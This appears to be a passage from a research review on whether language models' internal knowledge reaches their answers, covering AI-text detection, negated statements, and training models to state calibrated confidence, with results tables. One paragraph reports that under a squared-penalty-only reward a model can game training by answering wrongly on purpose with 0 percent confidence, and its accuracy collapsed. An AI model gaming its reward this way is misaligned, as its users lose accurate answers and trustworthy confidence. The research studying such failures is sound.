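| Test texts | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Other question | None added |
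|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | 4.28 | .11 | .13 | .04 | −.30 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.18 | −.35 | −.06 | −.19 | −.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | .32 | .03 | −.03 | −.12 |
| Chat messages | −.58 | −.29 | −.21 | .04 | .04 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries, although other models had written the AI texts in those collections. On the chats, the same training made the answers less accurate than chance. Accuracy on the chats was also reliably lower than after training with random labels or with the other question, so neither practice using the answer words nor practice judging texts explains the reversal.

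A rule learned from news can rank AI messages as more human than human ones when it is applied to chats. Suppose that AI news articles score 2 points higher than human ones on property A and 1 point higher on property B. A model trained on news might learn to score texts by 2A + B, with higher scores meaning more likely AI. Now suppose that AI chat messages score 1 point lower than human ones on A and half a point higher on B. The rule then scores AI messages 1.5 points lower than human ones, since 2(−1) + 0.5 = −1.5, and so ranks them as more human. The two properties are still useful cues in chats, and a rule learned from chats, such as −A + 0.5B, would score AI messages 1.25 points higher than human ones.

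The model seems to have learned cues from the news that were reversed in the chats. A probe trained on the base model to recognize AI-written news ranked the chats the wrong way, with a d′ of −.44. Classifiers that used only word or letter patterns from the news did the same, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than the model. If training on news had taught the model to follow these cues, its answers to individual chats should also correlate with the news probe's scores. The correlation was .68 after training with correct labels, .04 after training with random labels, and −.12 after training with the other question.

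The model still encoded the information needed to tell who wrote the chats, since probes trained on them worked almost as well after fine-tuning as before (a d′ of 1.32 against 1.42). The failure came from the shift effect rather than tracking error, because the model had learned the cues in news very well, but those cues pointed the other way in the chats. The coloured digits involved the same kind of reversal, except that the experimenters created it on purpose, whereas news and chats differ naturally. Good results on news and textbook texts did not reveal that the model would fail on the chats.

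The results with stereotype labels also support this account, though less clearly. AI texts were more formal than human ones in the textbook summaries but less formal in the newspaper passages. Compared with random labels, stereotype labels raised d′ by .29 on the summaries and lowered it by .29 on the passages, although the second difference could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a small number of labels can set the direction of a readout. It does not explain why ordinary post-training lowered sensitivity (d′), because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, had lowered d′ to about −.50 on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries.

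### Negated statements

Other researchers cannot repeat the authorship tests because the texts are confidential, under copyright or unpublished. Laubrock therefore ran the same analyses on public sets of true and false statements. On these sets, post-training mostly improved the answers. The hardest set for several base models contained negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The table shows the d′ for these statements. The highest value the test could measure was 4.54.

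| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | .80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | .06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because the models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

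A probe trained on plain statements suggests why the Apertus and OLMo 2 base models failed. It tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.43 for Apertus and −1.28 for OLMo 2). It had evidently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which indicates a true statement when the statement is plain but a false one when it contains "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

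The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped here but not with authorship. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300. A search found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and a search for word patterns can miss unusual phrasings.

The repair also shows that a perfect probe score does not prove that encoding stayed the same. Copying the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states at the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12 was alone enough for Laubrock to transfer 82 percent of the improvement. The base model could already read those states correctly, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded negation, even though probes could decode the truth perfectly before and after. In Apertus, the same copying transferred at most 23 percent.

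### Hints in the prompt

Post-training can also change how much weight a cue gets. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied hints towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Most base models already followed such hints in plain text. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints made it follow hints in chat format too. In two public training pipelines, the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests. The models' confidence without a hint did not reliably fall, so greater uncertainty does not explain the change.

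Weakening a cue does not teach a model when to trust it. Gupta and colleagues reduced a small model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75 percent of the wrong answers that misleading hints had added, but also 76 percent of the accuracy that correct hints had added.

### Longer texts and larger models

Despite the failure in the pilot, current models can recognize AI writing in some settings. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on English texts, typically of 150 to 300 words. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52 percent accuracy, those from 2024 and 2025 about 61 percent, and those from 2026 about 94 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97 percent on a mix of its own texts and human ones. The pilot used short German messages whose writers were told to sound like friends chatting, and any of these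 differences could have contributed to the failure.

The models in that study sometimes treated the same cue as evidence for opposite conclusions. For a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 cited its detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited its predictable transitions and uniform tone as signs of AI. Yuan and colleagues caution that such explanations may be after-the-fact justifications.

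Laubrock's open models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the reversed answers may be weaker or absent in larger models. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with answers in 16 models. On a question about the last letter of a word, the largest models' answers matched the nearly perfect accuracy of the probes. On two counting tasks, the probes were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the answers at every model size. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model answered 79 percent of grammar questions correctly, while a probe got all of them right. Because these gaps are in accuracy, they could come from a misplaced threshold as well as from cues with the wrong sign.

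## Confidence trained on one set of questions and used on another

A model trained on correctly labelled news learned cues to AI writing that led it to wrong answers on chat messages. Training a model to report its confidence could fail in the same way. Unlike temperature scaling, some newer methods train the model itself to state a probability with each answer, and reward it for both the answer and the probability. The model might learn to recognize in general when it is likely to be wrong, or only learn a rule that fits the training questions.

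### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose the model's answers to a certain kind of training question are right 70 percent of the time. If it states 70 percent, the average squared-error penalty is .7 × .3² + .3 × .7², or .21. If it states 90 percent, the average penalty rises to .7 × .1² + .3 × .9², or .25, and stating 50 percent gives the same penalty. For a true probability p and a stated probability q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

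When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over all the levels of risk at which a user might prefer no answer.

The reward for correctness is essential because, without it, a model can avoid any penalty by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0 percent confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with the squared penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. If the reward for correctness is kept but the penalty is doubled, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct earns an average reward of p(2p − 1),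 which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. With this reward, accuracy on one dataset fell from 21 to 10 percent on the hardest questions and from 63 to 53 percent on the easiest.

### Why the reward guarantees nothing elsewhere

The confidence that scores best in training depends on how often the model is right on the training questions. Suppose it solves 90 percent of short mathematics problems and 50 percent of long ones, and learns to state 90 percent for short questions and 50 percent for long ones. No other numbers based on length would score better. If it then receives short trivia questions and gets only 10 percent of them right, it may still state 90 percent, and nothing corrects it because training has ended. Its average penalty is then .73, compared with .09 if it stated 10 percent.

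Damani and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were right, using the same answers but a squared penalty for one and a logarithmic penalty for the other. On the training task, HotpotQA, their calibration errors (ECE) were similar, at .09 for the squared-penalty classifier and .07 for the logarithmic one. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the errors were .06 and .64 respectively, while on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K they were .63 and .07. The model got 12 percent of the SimpleQA questions and 80 percent of the GSM8K problems right. The squared-penalty classifier must therefore have given low probabilities on both sets and the logarithmic one high probabilities, a difference that could not be seen in their HotpotQA results.

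### From HotpotQA to other questions

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these questions, many with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for correct answers.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE, rewarded only for correctness |
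|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | .34 | .60 | .88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | .16 | .55 | .60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | .19 | .72 | .61 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | .06 | .73 | .38 |
| HotpotQA (training task) | 62.1% | .03 | .69 | .37 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | .20 | .74 | .20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | .30 | .73 | .09 |

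The AUC averaged .68 on the six other sets, about the same as on HotpotQA, so the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones partly carried over. The level of confidence did not carry over, and calibration was good where accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA but poor where it was much higher or lower. The training made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, where the original model had an ECE of .00. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high outside the training task.

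Given the ECE and accuracy figures, mean confidence was at most 46 percent on SimpleQA and at least 61 percent on CommonsenseQA. The Brier scores suggest that it was close to both limits, so it rose by only about 15 points between the two datasets while accuracy rose by 79. This is the regression toward an average seen in LifeEval, here with a sensitivity to difficulty of about .2. The line through these two points crosses perfect calibration at 54 percent accuracy, which is between the model's accuracy on HotpotQA with all its paragraphs (62 percent) and with some removed (44 percent).

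A second model, trained on mathematics, did worse. By the same calculation, its mean confidence was about 66 percent on SimpleQA, where it was right 12 percent of the time, and about 56 percent on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 90 percent of the time.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues at Cohere Labs (June 2026) tried to improve transfer by training a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. They argue that the two numbers should measure different things. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so they compare the first number with the share of 32 attempts that succeed. After answering, it can assess that particular answer, so they compare the second number with whether the answer is right. Both comparisons use a squared penalty, and the model also earns a reward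 for correctness.

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The confidence columns below combine the averages they report for right and wrong answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) refers to the second number.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Confidence before reasoning | Confidence after answering | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
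| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 75% | 77% | .028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 52% | 43% | .093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 59% | 71% | .082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 37% | 35% | .296 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 93% | 83% | .022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 89% | 59% | .025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89% | 68% | .111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88% | 45% | .399 |

The calibration error was much lower than with a reward for correctness alone, which gave errors of .32 to .94 on the three unfamiliar sets. It was also lower than with the reward of Damani and colleagues, which gave the 7B model errors of .15 on GPQA, .16 on TriviaQA and .55 on SimpleQA in the same set-up. The mathematics figures may look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

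They interpret SimpleQA separately because it differs most from the training data and because accuracy near 5 percent leaves few right answers for estimating calibration and discrimination. Three attempts at each of 4,326 questions give about 13,000 answers, of which roughly 650 are right. Having so few right answers makes the AUC less certain, but it cannot explain overconfidence of 30 to 40 points. Both models were well calibrated on mathematics, so most of the overconfidence comes from the change in questions.

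Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first number helps because it reflects signs of difficulty in the question itself. This is plausible for the 7B model, whose first number fell from 75 percent on mathematics to 37 percent on SimpleQA. But the 30B model's first number was about 90 percent on every set, and only its second number changed with accuracy.

Pairing each number with the right target still mattered for both models. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, calibration error rose on all three unfamiliar sets, for example from .11 to .26 for the 30B model on TriviaQA. On mathematics, the training subject, the swap barely changed the 7B model's error, so a test on mathematics alone would have missed the benefit of correct pairing for that model.

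### Why stated confidence is hard to move

A model can learn to use a low number only if it sometimes states one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses before this training. The pressure to state number i more often is

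π_i·(u_i − J)

where π_i is how often the model already states it, u_i is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all the numbers the model states.

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time but nearly always states 95 percent confidence. Stating 40 percent instead would cut its average penalty from .54 to .24. But if it states 40 percent in only one of every thousand answers, training pushes it toward that number about 90 times more weakly than if it did so in one of every ten.

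In one test, a model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues was given a harder set of mathematics problems than before. Its accuracy fell by 39.1 percent, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 percent. The problem can therefore occur even when the subject stays the same.

Wang and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly across the full confidence range. The fine-tuning improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Finlay and colleagues ran into a similar problem and trained the first number alone for 400 steps in the 7B model and 100 in the 30B model. The shorter stage might explain why the 30B model's first number hardly varied, but the two models also differed in design and learning rate.

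### Learning from agreement between two answers

Rewards for correctness require an answer key. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this by using agreement between answers as a substitute for correctness. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each calibration question twice.
2. The researchers record only whether the second answer agrees with the first.
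3. They give each first answer a score, based either on its token probabilities or on a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.
4. They fit a step function that turns scores into rates of agreement and never falls as the score rises.

If 100 first answers have scores close to .95 and the second answer agrees with the first in 70 cases, a new answer with a score near .95 gets 70 percent confidence. Pooling many questions gives a usable rate, even though a single pair of answers is little evidence about any one question. Once these rates are known, the model needs to answer a new question only once.

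The table gives the average calibration error when the calibration and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets. The mathematics sets are GSM8K and PolyMath, which has problems in eight languages. In the last column, the calibration and test problems were in different languages. In the bottom row, confidence comes directly from agreement with 100 further answers to each test question.

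| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Science and trivia, same set | Science and trivia, other set | Mathematics, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | .102 | .101 | .293 | .290 | .135 |
| Two answers, token-probability score | .045 | .140 | .094 | .180 | .081 |
| Two answers, internal-activity score | .046 | .095 | .119 | .157 | .076 |
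| 100 further answers | .037 | .035 | .144 | .141 | .045 |

The internal-activity version did better than raw token probabilities in every comparison, although its advantage almost disappeared on another mathematics set. The token-probability version matched it on familiar mathematics, but when the questions changed it did worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to correct. Zollo and colleagues conclude that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another. The models they tested solved an average of 91 percent of GSM8K problems but 78 percent of PolyMath problems, so a step function fitted to one set could easily be wrong for the other.

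The good results across languages may not extend to all languages, because the eight tested are all widely spoken, including English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models badly calibrated in languages with little training text, even though the tuning data did not include those languages.

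### When a model repeats the same mistake

Agreement is itself a cue to correctness, and its validity can change. On some of the misleading medical questions, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong. The average overconfidence of a method that predicts agreement therefore has two parts:

confidence − accuracy = (confidence − agreement) + (agreement − accuracy)

Zollo and colleagues prove that calibration error measured against agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions grows, if new questions come from the same source. They do not claim this for other sources, and the proof doesn't cover the gap between agreement and accuracy. They acknowledge that the method will inherit a model's consistent mistakes.

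Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, measured the gap between agreement and accuracy in a model trained on mathematics. On five mathematics sets, the model's repeated answers agreed 74 percent of the time and 64 percent of answers were right. On five sets of factual questions, agreement was 63 percent but accuracy was only 31 percent, so the gap grew from 10 to 32 points. A method that predicted this model's agreement perfectly could still be badly overconfident on facts. The AUC of agreement fell from .90 to .74, but agreement was still useful for deciding which answers to check first.

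One likely reason is that a model can make many different mistakes on a mathematics problem, so separate attempts often produce different wrong answers. But a false association between a name and a fact tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

### What predicts successful transfer

Ni and colleagues also compared methods that learn confidence from mathematics questions and apply it to factual ones. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, ECE rose from .105 to .354, and with a related reward method it rose from .139 to .483. A separate small network that took the model's internal activity as input had an ECE of .103 on mathematics and .104 on facts.

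That network's training targets may have helped. The target was the model's success rate on the question if the answer was right, and zero if it was wrong. For a question the model solves half the time, the average target is .25 instead of .5, and this downward bias can offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. But the bias does not seem to explain everything, since a version trained on plain right-or-wrong labels had errors of .04 to .13 on three of the factual sets.

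The network was trained on answers the model gave throughout its own training, while its accuracy was changing. An otherwise similar network trained only on the finished model's answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of .176 on facts. This fits the idea that training on varied answers helps, though the study covers only one family of models.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in several model families, signals of confidence in the models' internal activity transferred between datasets that required similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that calibration training mostly sharpens a signal already present in the original model, and that the signal's strength varies across datasets. Together with the AUCs above, these results suggest that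 models have some general information about their own reliability, but that how they convert it into a percentage depends heavily on the training questions.

Similarity of subject therefore helps predict whether confidence training will transfer, but not reliably. The token-probability method failed to transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, while the 30B CALIBER model was as well calibrated on graduate-level science as on mathematics.

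Similar accuracy predicts low calibration error better, but this is partly because a model that gives the same confidence on every question looks calibrated wherever its accuracy matches that confidence. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee a low calibration error. The 30B CALIBER model was right on 58 percent of GPQA and 57 percent of TriviaQA, but its calibration error was more than four times as large on TriviaQA.

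Confidence learned on one set of questions transfers to another when the cue it relies on still predicts accuracy, but a developer can't tell from a single training set whether it will. Damani, Finlay, Ni and their colleagues each trained on one kind of question. A more informative experiment would train on several subjects where accuracy differs widely and check calibration in each one separately, as Wald and colleagues did across environments. It would then test on a subject left out of training. The test should include questions the model nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong, because a model that always reports a confidence near its average training accuracy can't be calibrated on both.
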